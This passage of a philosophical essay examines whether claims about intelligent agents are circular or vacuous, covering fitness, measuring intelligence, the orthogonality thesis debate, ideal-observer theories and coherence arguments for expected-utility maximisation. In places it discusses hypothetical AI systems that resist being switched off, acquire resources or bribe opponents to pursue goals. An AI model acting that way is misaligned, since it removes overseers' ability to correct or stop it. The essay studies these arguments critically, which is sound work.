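Biologists have faced a similar charge for much longer. If the fittest organisms are simply the ones that survive, "survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive. In *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), Susan Mills and John Beatty answered that fitness is a disposition, like solubility. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Likewise, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can be expected to leave in its environment, regardless of how many it actually leaves. If an animal is equally likely to have six offspring or none, its expected number is three. If lightning kills it young, it was still as fit as an identical twin that lived to breed.

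Legg and Hutter argue the same way about intelligence, using a game as their example. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You receive the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player says yes. But in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes, and a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count the player who said yes as more intelligent, because they take intelligence to mean choosing the action most likely to succeed given the available evidence.

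Under either definition, the better-equipped contestant can lose, so "the fitter twin survived" and "the cleverer player won" can both be false. But the general principles are still close to truisms. Fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring because of what "expected number" means, and more intelligent agents tend to achieve more of their goals because of how Legg and Hutter define intelligence. Biology gets its empirical content from claims about particular traits, such as that dark moths are fitter than pale ones on sooty trees. A biologist can test that by putting both kinds on the bark and counting how many of each the birds eat.

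The claim that intelligent agents acquire resources is like the claim about moths. It describes a particular behaviour that isn't part of the definition, so it needs its own evidence. People who study AI can separate skill from luck more easily than people who study generals, because they can run copies of the same program on the same task many times, while Lee fought at Gettysburg only once.

### Measuring intelligence without looking at X

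Alexander's questions about Lee suggest a general test for circularity, which is whether someone can measure an agent's intelligence without looking at whether it does X. The barbell provided this kind of independent measure for the stone. If one exists for intelligence, the claim that agents above a certain score do X isn't circular, though it may be false.

Suppose X is resource acquisition. A strategy game that awards points for captured territory is a bad measure of intelligence, because hoarding territory itself raises the score. A test that mixes algebra, translation and bus timetables is better. Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number, and time horizons, which rate tasks by how long they take people, can also work, as long as their tasks don't involve X.

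Legg and Hutter's measure fails the test as it stands, because E includes environments in which acquiring resources earns rewards. But *Measuring Intelligence through Games* notes that the same formula works with a smaller set of environments. A researcher could drop every environment in which X earns rewards, score agents on the rest, and then check whether they do X. An agent couldn't raise its score by doing X, so a link between the score and X would be an empirical finding.

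This repair is hard to apply to resource acquisition. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, resources help with almost any goal. If that is right, acquiring them helps in nearly all open-ended environments, and a researcher who excludes those environments has few left for testing. The more widely useful X is, the harder it is to measure intelligence independently of it. The practical solution is to use tasks that offer nothing to acquire, such as an examination in which every candidate gets the same desk, paper and three hours. Such tasks test only part of what people mean by intelligence, but the claimant can at least specify which part.

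The agents should also be scored for intelligence before anyone checks whether they did X. A judge who lowers an agent's score after learning that it did not do X has made X part of the measure, even if the test never mentioned it.

### One ability or many

An independent measure is useful only if the tested abilities are related to X. Barbell scores would not help us predict who can lift the stone if lifting stones used different muscles. People who talk about "intelligence" in general assume that performance in one field predicts performance in others fairly well.

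People who do well at one kind of mental task do tend to do well at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, and he proposed that a single general factor explained this. Legg and Hutter describe wide agreement that standard intelligence tests, properly used, all measure approximately the same thing. The scores are stable over a person's life and predict academic success well.

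In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that many separate abilities could produce the same correlations, so they do not prove that people have one general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25, which gives their scores a correlation of about 0.5 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). A statistician would find a common factor in the results even though no single ability is used in all the tests. Whether people have one general ability or many separate ones hardly matters for predicting what they will do. But it matters a good deal for machines, because if the abilities are separate, engineers may build some without the others.

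Alexander defended the idea of general intelligence by comparing people with dogs. Dogs are much worse than people at military strategy, chess, mathematics and cooking. People did not evolve separate organs for chess and submarine warfare, so something more general must explain why we are better at both. Alexander expects a superintelligence to outperform people across fields in the same way. The other commenter thought this less certain. Most evidence that a high IQ helps in life comes from the middle of the range, and the commenter suspected that somewhere above 135 the benefits fade or give way to loneliness. That suspicion rested on second-hand summaries of one long-running study, so it is weak evidence of a ceiling, although data on the top of the range are indeed lacking.

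Machines may have uneven abilities in ways that people do not. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes separate scales for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each from 0 to 100, and a being that scores 0, 42 and 98 on them. Such a being would probably have lost out to more balanced rivals during evolution, but a laboratory could build one and keep it running. On these scales it makes no sense to ask whether it is more intelligent than a being that scores 50 on all three. A threshold claim could still set a minimum for each scale.

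Real programs can have lopsided abilities. Legg and Hutter mention that a program can get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything outside the test. A high score is a sign of broader ability in a person because people who can solve such puzzles can usually do a great deal else. The same may not be true of a program built to solve puzzles.

Test results suggest that the abilities of language models overlap substantially. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one factor did. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores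 between models, and that the first accounted for most of it.

That supports using a single measure, but the comparisons include both small models and very large ones, and a model trained with far more computing power tends to be better at everything. A strong common factor is unsurprising in such a mixed group, and it doesn't follow that models of similar size would show one as clearly. We also can't tell from benchmark scores whether a model will hoard resources or resist shutdown without testing for it.

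### Intelligence in two senses

Someone with a good measure of intelligence may use it in one part of an argument and rely on a different notion of intelligence elsewhere. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival makes this mistake. They reconstruct the case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together these are supposed to show that a superintelligence might have goals that are fatal to us.

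Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. When people imagine a machine beyond human control, they think of general intelligence, the human kind and more of it. They think instead of instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end, when they say that intelligence can serve any goal. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid even if both premises are true.

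They argue that neither sense of intelligence can serve for both. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop, so a machine that greatly exceeds us in virtually every domain should be able to do that too. Instrumental intelligence has a different problem. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. If it can step back that far from the game, it could presumably also ask whether winning at Go is worth it, and they write that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary."

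The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that there are two kinds of intelligence to confuse. He points out that all the machine's dangerous thoughts, including the one about the bank, serve its aim of winning. The machine can also consider the thought that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the thought is false whenever the killing doesn't reduce its wins, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe falsehoods. If "bad" means that it adds to the world's suffering, the machine may well agree and carry on, since it doesn't care about suffering.

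Dung also thinks a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals, but he agrees with Bostrom that an agent usually serves its current goals best by keeping them. People sometimes revise their deepest aims, but Dung replies that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. He adds that machines may differ from us. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results over others, can make it skilled at pursuing almost any reward, however pointless. For example, some game-playing programs have learned to move in endless circles because that earned points. These programs had narrow skills, though, and Dung leaves open whether a system trained on just any reward could learn to handle the wider world.

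These replies answer the charge of arbitrariness. The machine's thinking doesn't have to stop anywhere, because a thought that leads away from the goal can occur to it without motivating it. But the replies defend only the claim that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, writers on AI risk tend to establish this possibility and then write as though they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

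Häggström's own defence reintroduces the circularity. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is the "not intelligent enough" reply applied to goals instead of intelligence. Whenever an agent gives up its final goal on reflection, the defender can say that it was never the final goal.

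Häggström does allow that a goal could change in one way. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors's question "has a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which is part of the theory he is defending. The theory would fail if objective moral truths were bound to motivate any superintelligence, as in the optimists' argument that Dung rejects, but Häggström doubts that they are.

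The remedy is the same for goals as for intelligence. Someone would have to identify the machine's final goal beforehand, from its earlier choices or its design, and then check whether it keeps that goal after thinking it over.

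## Ideal reasoners defined by reaching the right answer

Moral philosophers often explain rightness in terms of what an ideal judge would approve of, or a person's reasons for acting in terms of what she would want if she were fully rational. These explanations face the same objection that Häggström conceded about final goals. The judge may count as ideal only because she reaches the right answer, and if so, her agreement tells us nothing about what that answer is.

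### The "whatever it takes" problem

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks that the gods' love makes the act pious, while Socrates thinks that the gods love it because it is pious. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, the sentence they agree on is consistent with both views, so it can't settle which is right.

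In the late 1980s the philosophers Mark Johnston and Crispin Wright examined a sentence of the same form about colour: "A thing is red if and only if it looks red to suitable observers in suitable conditions." What this sentence claims depends on what "suitable" means. In his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, Wright credits Johnston with the idea that words like "suitable" can be read in two ways. A suitable observer may be someone who sees the way most people do most of the time, or someone in whom nothing interferes with the ability to detect red.

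If "suitable" has the latter meaning, the sentence can't be false, because whenever a red thing looks grey to somebody, something must by definition have interfered. A sentence like this can be written for any property. For example, a mushroom is poisonous if and only if it looks poisonous to someone who has whatever it takes to see which mushrooms are poisonous. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a mushroom is poisonous.

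In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright therefore required a substantial specification, one that describes the observer and the conditions without just saying "whatever makes the judgement correct". His conditions for colour are that the object is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, that the light is that of a cloudy summer noon outdoors, and that the observer is attentive and has normal eyesight. Someone could check these without knowing what colour the object is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright also required that the conditions presuppose no facts about the object's colour. Even "its colour stays the same while you look" breaks this rule, because it assumes that the object has a colour before anyone judges it. The rule resembles the demand that intelligence be measured independently of the behaviour being predicted.

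Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, shows the effect of replacing a trivial specification with a substantial one. It is true by definition that a thing is square if and only if it looks square, in conditions good for judging shape by sight, to people who can judge shapes correctly by sight. If we instead specify statistically normal people, good light and a plain view, the sentence may well still be true, but we can't know this just by thinking about what "square" means, because measuring the thing might show that it isn't the shape it looks. Wright holds that the same replacement for "red" gives a sentence we can still know to be true by reflection alone. From this difference he concludes that our best judgements determine which things are red but only track which things are square.

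Someone who wants to know what ideal reasoners would do can make the same replacement without taking a view on colour. They can remove any words that guarantee the answer, describe the reasoner in terms that a person could check without knowing the answer, and see whether the conclusion still follows. If removing those words leaves no description, the claim has the same defect as the trivial reading of "sufficiently", on which the only test of whether an agent is intelligent enough to do X is whether it does X.

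### Firth's ideal observer

Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, discuss theories on which an act or outcome is valuable if people would favour it "under suitable conditions". A related and much-discussed theory comes from the American philosopher Roderick Firth. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. He arrived at the observer's traits by considering what people already expect of a good moral judge:

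- The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, such as who did what and what came of it.
- It is "omnipercipient", which means that it can picture every fact and every consequence as vividly as if it were seeing them.
- It is disinterested, so it has no stake in the fortunes of any particular person or thing.
- It is dispassionate, so it feels no jealousy, love or other emotion towards particular people that might sway it.
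- It is consistent, so it doesn't approve of an act on Monday and condemn the same act on Tuesday.
- In other respects it is a normal person.

The word "non-ethical" keeps the right answer out of the description of the observer. An observer who also knew every ethical fact would approve of exactly the right acts, but only because we had defined the observer that way. "Fair" would raise the same problem if it meant giving each person what is right. But much of what we want from a fair judge is to be disinterested and dispassionate, and both are psychological traits. For example, we can find out whether a judge owns shares in the defendant's company without first deciding who should win the case.

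The last trait is less secure, because "normal" has the same two readings as it does for colour. If it means "having sound moral feelings", the definition is circular. If it means "like most people", the definition is substantial, but morality then depends on what most people happen to be like. Yates quotes Simon Blackburn's objection that if everybody came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this would show only that "everyone has deteriorated". A common repair is to tie the definition to normal people as they actually are, so that later changes in human feeling don't change what is right. Grass would likewise stay green if surgeons altered everyone's eyes so that it looked red. The definition remains substantial, but the repair doesn't explain why present-day people should be the standard.

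Two observers with Firth's traits could also disagree. Both might know everything and have no favourites, yet one might care more about equality and the other about total happiness. Because Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer, an act that only one of them approved of would not be right. So the definition doesn't guarantee that any act is right, which is good evidence that he hasn't built the right answer into his description of the observer. If "normal" is read statistically, Firth meets Wright's demand, but we have to find out by some other means what his observer would approve of.

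Adding traits can make the observer's verdicts easier to predict, at a cost. Campbell (2018) identifies moral value with what draws a suitable response from a spectator who is properly informed, rational, benevolent and otherwise minimal. We can recognise benevolence without a theory of right and wrong, so the description isn't trivial on that account. But if a critic doubts that kindness matters morally, it won't help to tell her that a benevolent spectator would approve of it. She will want to know why the spectator has to be benevolent. ("Suitable" and "properly" would need spelling out as well.)

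### Smith's fully rational agent

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) describes a more ambitious ideal, a fully rational agent whose intrinsic desires (for things wanted for their own sake) reveal what is worth wanting. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith restated the argument and explained why he now thinks it fails.

The agent's beliefs and desires must be immune to reasoned criticism. Its beliefs about how to achieve its ends must contain no gaps or errors, and its desire for the means must be as strong as its ends and the odds of success warrant. Its intrinsic desires must be general rather than one-off, and they must form a coherent, unified set. Someone could apply most of these standards without knowing what is worth wanting, so the description has substance up to this point.

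But very different sets of desires can meet those standards. Of two perfectly informed and coherent agents, one may want above all that people enjoy themselves, and the other that people understand the universe. To avoid the conclusion that what is desirable varies from person to person, Smith added the requirement that a state of affairs is desirable only if all fully rational agents would converge on wanting it.

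The requirement of agreement covers every possible being whose desires are immune to reasoned criticism, because agreement among only the people who happen to exist could be an accident. If everyone alive wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, they would all agree, but other possible people might all have wanted something else.

All those beings could be coherent and know which means lead to which ends, yet still want different things. In 1994 Smith hoped that moral argument would lead to agreement. He expected people to drop moral beliefs that no good argument supports as religious thinking lost influence and they became better at critical thinking. Their desires would change with their beliefs, and in the limit ideal reasoners would agree on both.

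Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected in 2010 that such arguments are only as good as their premises. Smith illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent philosophers, and each considers the other's premises carefully and finds seemingly satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, while Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who judges them by principles that people could justify to one another.

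We can't tell whether either of them is an ideal reasoner by asking who started from credible premises, if "credible" means "likely to lead to knowledge of what is desirable". We would need to know what is desirable first, and the ideal reasoner was supposed to tell us that. Lillehammer (1999), in *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, rules out the same move for accounts of reasons in general. Such an account can't define favourable circumstances simply as those that lead people to endorse ends they already had independent reason to pursue.

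In the book, Smith tried to disqualify the reasoners with bad premises by accusing them of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he never showed how to recognise either fault without assuming what ideal reasoners would conclude. For example, Shinger and Shcanlon may each think the other is arrogant for dismissing a sound argument.

So Smith's original account meets Wright's demand, except for its claim that fully rational agents would agree. If that claim is a prediction about coherent and well-informed agents, Smith gave no adequate reason to believe it. If agreement is part of what makes agents fully rational, the claim is true by definition, and we can't tell whether any agent is, or could be, fully rational in this sense. Smith himself says that his attempt to show that anything is desirable failed.

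Smith has since argued that the standard for an ideal agent comes from what an agent is. We can likewise rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts, and that standard comes from what a parasite is, not from any moral assumption. For Smith, an agent is something that finds out how to satisfy its desires and acts accordingly. On his view, the best account of an ideal agent is the one on which it most reliably does what it has reason to do, in changed circumstances as well as present ones. An agent is less reliable if its neighbours, or its own future self, may interfere with it. Smith therefore describes ideal agents as wanting everyone to have the abilities that agents need and wanting not to interfere with anyone.

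These desires are now part of the description, as benevolence is in Campbell's. Smith includes them for the sake of robustness, which he explains without assuming any moral claims, so the argument isn't circular. But this reason is open to doubt, because although a person's plans are safer if her neighbours are considerate, they would seem to be safer still if she is also ruthless. Smith excludes that case by counting an agent as ideal only if it lives among other ideal agents. A critic could reply that this is a standard for whole communities, while the comparison with parasites supports only a standard for individuals.

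### Hofstadter's superrational players

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave his ideal reasoners a much simpler task. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, he described a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table gives the first player's payoff and then the second player's:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
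|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| **First player defects** | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

On the usual analysis, each player should defect. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns $5 instead of $3, and if the other player defects, it earns $1 instead of nothing. But two players who both reason this way get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

Hofstadter thought that truly rational players would do better. He called them superrational, and described them as players who take into account that the others are superrational too and will reason as they do. His argument runs like this:

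1. Both players are superrational, face the same payoffs and know this about each other.
2. Superrational players reason alike, so both will make the same choice.
3. So the only possible outcomes are $3 each and $1 each.
4. Since $3 is better than $1, each player cooperates.

Step 2 comes from the description, which doesn't mention cooperation. The argument isn't trivial, because if both players got $4 for defecting together, the same reasoning would lead superrational players to defect.

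Still, step 2 has to establish more than that the players will make the same choice. On the usual analysis, two perfectly rational players also make the same choice, because both defect, so a player can't work out what to choose just from knowing that the choices will match. To get from step 3 to step 4, she has to set aside the two cells with differing choices before she decides, as though she were choosing for both players at once. Many decision theorists think this is a mistake when neither player can influence the other, because she gets $1 or $2 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Hofstadter stipulates that his players don't reason that way.

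Wright's replacement works here too. Instead of stipulating that the choices match, let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. Cooperating then earns $3 × p on average. Defecting earns $1 × p plus $5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p dollars. Cooperating has the higher average when 3p is more than 5 − 4p, which means when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. For Hofstadter's players p is 100% by description, while for anybody else it is something to find out. (Theorists who reject his argument would reject this sum as well, for the same reason.)

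Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. Six cooperated and fourteen defected, so 106 of the 190 pairs (56%) made the same choice. Each cooperator earned $15 and each defector earned $43. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

The fourteen were not superrational, but saying so only applies the definition to them. The argument shows what players would do if they reasoned as Hofstadter describes. It becomes circular when someone uses it to show that all sufficiently intelligent players cooperate, but counts players as sufficiently intelligent only if they reason that way. The argument gives no reason to think that greater intelligence would lead players to treat their separate choices as one.

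### Building the ideal in steps

Defenders of ideal reasoners have a good reply to the charge of circularity. We can define the ideal by starting from ordinary people and adding improvements that we already recognise, without referring to its results.

Suppose two friends under a street lamp can't agree whether a scarf is navy or black, so they look at it again in daylight. They can tell that daylight is better for judging its colour without already knowing the colour, because people often disagree under street lamps and seldom do in daylight. The philosopher Philip Pettit bases his account of normal conditions on this way of settling disagreements. As Yates reports it, people withhold judgement when they disagree and learn to discount the conditions in which disagreements regularly arise. Normal conditions are then those "fit to survive practices of resolving discrepancies".

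Moral judgement can be improved in comparable ways. Someone who has just learned a relevant fact is better placed to judge than before, and a judge with money at stake in a case should step aside. We accept these as improvements even when we don't know the right verdict. Firth's observer is roughly what we get by taking them as far as possible. Since we have independent reasons for each improvement, Firth's observer isn't merely whoever gets the answer right.

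The reply is weak because people who take only approved steps may still reach different conclusions. Smith (2025) makes this point in *The Ethics of Agency* about reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method for justifying moral beliefs. You compare your general principles with your judgements about particular cases. Where they conflict, you revise whichever you are less sure of, and you continue until they all fit together. In the wider form of the method, you also consider other people's principles and their reasons for them.

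Imagine Anna and Ben both believe we should always do whatever saves the most lives. Both also believe it would be wrong to kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Anna is 90% sure about the patient and 70% sure of the principle, while Ben is 70% sure about the patient and 90% sure of the principle. When they notice the conflict, Anna drops the principle and Ben changes his mind about the patient. They had the same information, neither broke a rule of the method, and both now have more coherent beliefs. Telling each other their reasons may not lead them to agree, since each may find the other's reasons less convincing than the belief those reasons are meant to overturn.

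The same difficulty arises outside ethics. Wright observes that if what you ought to believe depends on what you already believe, we can expect rational inquirers to converge only if they start with "the same baggage". He doubts that this affects much of what we regard as factual. Two people who disagree about whether a table is square, for example, can measure it, and the lengths of its sides don't depend on what either of them believed beforehand. But two people may agree on everything that happened in a film and still disagree about whether it was funny, without either having made a mistake.

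Someone who claims that all ideal reasoners would have the same aims therefore has to identify something that would lead reasoners with different starting points to agree, as measurement does for shapes. Smith's argument from robustness is an attempt to do this. Without such an account, a defender can still describe what Anna and Ben would each want if they were better informed and more coherent, but they may want different things.

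## Vacuity: the claim that advanced agents would maximise expected utility

Anna and Ben end up with different beliefs, but each set is coherent. Some writers on AI have hoped to learn something about advanced agents from coherence alone, whatever the agents want. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would choose coherently, so we could describe its choices as maximising expected utility for one consistent set of preferences. Omohundro sketched this argument and Yudkowsky developed it. Critics reply that the conclusion is empty, because any behaviour fits the description.

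### Three cents for nothing

Coherence arguments usually begin with an agent whose preferences are circular. Suppose a trader starts with an apple, prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it likes better.

1. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a cherry.
2. It pays a cent to swap the cherry for a banana.
3. It pays a cent to swap the banana for an apple.

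The trader has its apple back and is three cents poorer. After a hundred rounds it will have lost $3. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

An agent that gave each fruit a fixed value and swapped only for something worth more could not end up like this, because a series of gains never leads back to the starting value. For the trader's choices to fit such values, an apple would have to be worth more than a banana, a banana more than a cherry and a cherry more than an apple, which would make an apple worth more than itself.

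### What the theorems prove

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley set out the coherence argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

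A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The fruit trader's strategy is dominated because the trader could have kept both the apple and the three cents.

The second premise is a threshold claim, so if somebody money-pumps an impressive AI, a defender can make the usual reply that it wasn't sufficiently advanced. Thornley challenges the first premise instead. He examined the theorems that people cite for it and concluded that none of them establishes it.

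The best known is the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. According to the theorem, we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
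- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other probability between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B if the chance of C is high enough.

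The theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Some other results are, but they don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they don't restrict what the agent prefers. The complete class theorem links dominated strategies to expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

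To derive the four axioms from avoiding losses, a defender therefore needs to show that an agent that violates any one of them can be money-pumped. The fruit trades are a money pump against agents with circular preferences, which violate transitivity. Thornley argues that there is no convincing money pump against agents that violate completeness.

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was exactly indifferent between them would take the egg if we added a dollar to it. But many people who prefer neither would still prefer neither after we added the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

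A trader might try to exploit the gap by getting the owner of the egg and the dollar to swap both for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave her a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps, and she can avoid the loss by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She may still give up the egg and the dollar for the album, but then she keeps the album. Thornley proves that an agent that has transitive strict preferences and can foresee the trades never has to act against a preference to follow this rule. Such an agent avoids the pump, but its preferences are still incomplete, so we can't represent it as maximising expected utility.

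The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought Thornley was too hard on the earlier writers, since people who put a theorem into plain English often leave out some of its assumptions. But the two agreed on a corrected statement: if an agent has complete preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies, we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The remaining question is whether an advanced agent would have complete preferences. One commenter thought it reasonable to assume so and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without complete preferences. Another replied that completeness is unrealistic, because comparing everything with everything else takes more computation than any real agent has.

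### Whether it is worth being unexploitable

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) divides the argument differently. He rejects three claims that it needs in order to succeed and be useful: that there is a money pump for every axiom, that advanced AI would avoid all such pumps, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

He suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour, but he finds no pump for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it will not accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and also a penny to avoid a risk of one in a trillion. The agent gets some protection for its penny each time, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though its choices may seem foolish. An AI that gave infinite weight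 to the suffering of infinitely many people might reasonably behave like this.

The argument that advanced AI would avoid money pumps rests on the effort that goes into making it competent. Developers improve their systems and drop the weaker ones, and AI will increasingly help with this work. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should make systems less exploitable. Bales accepts that it probably will, but he doubts that it will eliminate exploitability.

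Companies also face strong pressure to decide well, yet many boards vote by simple majority. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Carol and Alice). The board's preferences are circular, although no individual director's are. Since boards keep voting this way, either circular preferences do them little harm or majority voting has advantages that make up for it.

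An AI might have equally good reasons to leave some of its preferences circular. A money pump does no harm unless someone operates it, and that person has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Someone who wants to exploit the agent can also lie to it, threaten it or trade on better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these.

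Coherence also has drawbacks. The work spent on removing circular preferences could go into something more useful, such as teaching the system about the stock market. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world takes an impossible amount of computation, although a system could approximate the results. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A also faces a difficulty when training its own successor. If it makes the successor's preferences transitive by giving it a preference for A over C, the successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the first AI considers a change for the worse.

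Bales therefore settles for a weaker conclusion, that the risk of exploitation will push AI towards behaving more like an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations it meets often or where people are likely to exploit it. The company boards are some evidence against the stronger claim that advanced agents never fall for a money pump, so that claim isn't vacuous as long as we know what the agent values.

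### A utility function for any behaviour

We often don't know what an agent values, and in that case we can always invent a utility function that makes its behaviour perfect. In a 2018 essay Shah gave a general recipe:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy is to take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Here a history is everything that has happened so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. If the fruit trader holds an apple and somebody offers a cherry for a cent, the recipe gives swapping a score of 1 and refusing a score of 0. The other two swaps also score 1 each. The trader gets 3 points for going round the circle and would get fewer if it refused any swap, so it maximises U even while it is being money-pumped.

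The recipe could fail if refusing one swap brought the trader ten extra offers, because it could then lose one point and gain ten. A commenter who had used a similar construction in a paper pointed out that giving the trader 0 on every step after its first departure from the policy fixes this. Any departure then lowers the total, however long the trading goes on.

Bales gets the same result for a similar series of trades by attaching times to the goods. Perhaps the trader values a cherry at one o'clock more than an apple at one o'clock, a banana at two more than a cherry at two, and an apple at three more than a banana at three. These preferences are not circular, because an apple at one and an apple at three are different goods.

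The recipe makes "this agent maximises the expected utility of some function" vacuous if the function may depend on the whole history and on the agent's own actions. Every possible behaviour fits the statement, so it doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. U doesn't help either, because we have to know the agent's policy before we can write U down.

But the recipe doesn't make von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem false or useless. Shah regards the theorem as a way of describing preferences compactly. An agent facing 1,000 possible outcomes has 499,500 pairs to compare, plus infinitely many lotteries. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, 1,000 utilities are enough to describe them all.

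The vacuity objection also doesn't apply to predictions from a particular utility function. Omohundro's reasoning about a chess robot's off-switch starts from the assumption that the robot values each game at 1. Shah points out that Omohundro assumed from the outset that his systems had goals. Suppose two robots twitch on the floor. One wants to twitch as many times as possible, so it has a reason to prevent breakdowns and secure electricity. The other twitches only because random numbers drive its motors, and it does nothing about breakdowns. We can describe both as maximising expected utility, so that description doesn't explain why the first robot is worrying.

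An argument that runs from "advanced" to "maximises expected utility" to "seeks resources" therefore has to use the middle phrase in the same sense in both steps. Avoiding exploitation shows, at best, that some utility function fits the agent, while the step to seeking resources needs a function that values outcomes which resources help to bring about. Shah also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which the agent can foresee everything. Most of the axioms would then be irrelevant, and the theorem would require little more than that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He finds it incredible that anyone could deduce a catastrophe from that alone.

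In a later exchange, Shah agreed with a critic that maximising expected utility is no longer an empty description once we know an agent's counterfactual behaviour (what it would have done in other circumstances). Suppose we make three copies of the fruit trader and offer each a different pair of fruits at the same moment. One takes an apple over a banana, another a banana over a cherry, and the third a cherry over an apple. We can no longer explain these circular choices by saying that a fruit's value depends on the time. We could still say that it depends on which fruit the trader refused, so we have to exclude that too. But Shah noted that we learn a system's counterfactual behaviour by studying that particular system. We can't work it out if all we know is that the system is intelligent or coherent.

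### How shoppers can fail to maximise

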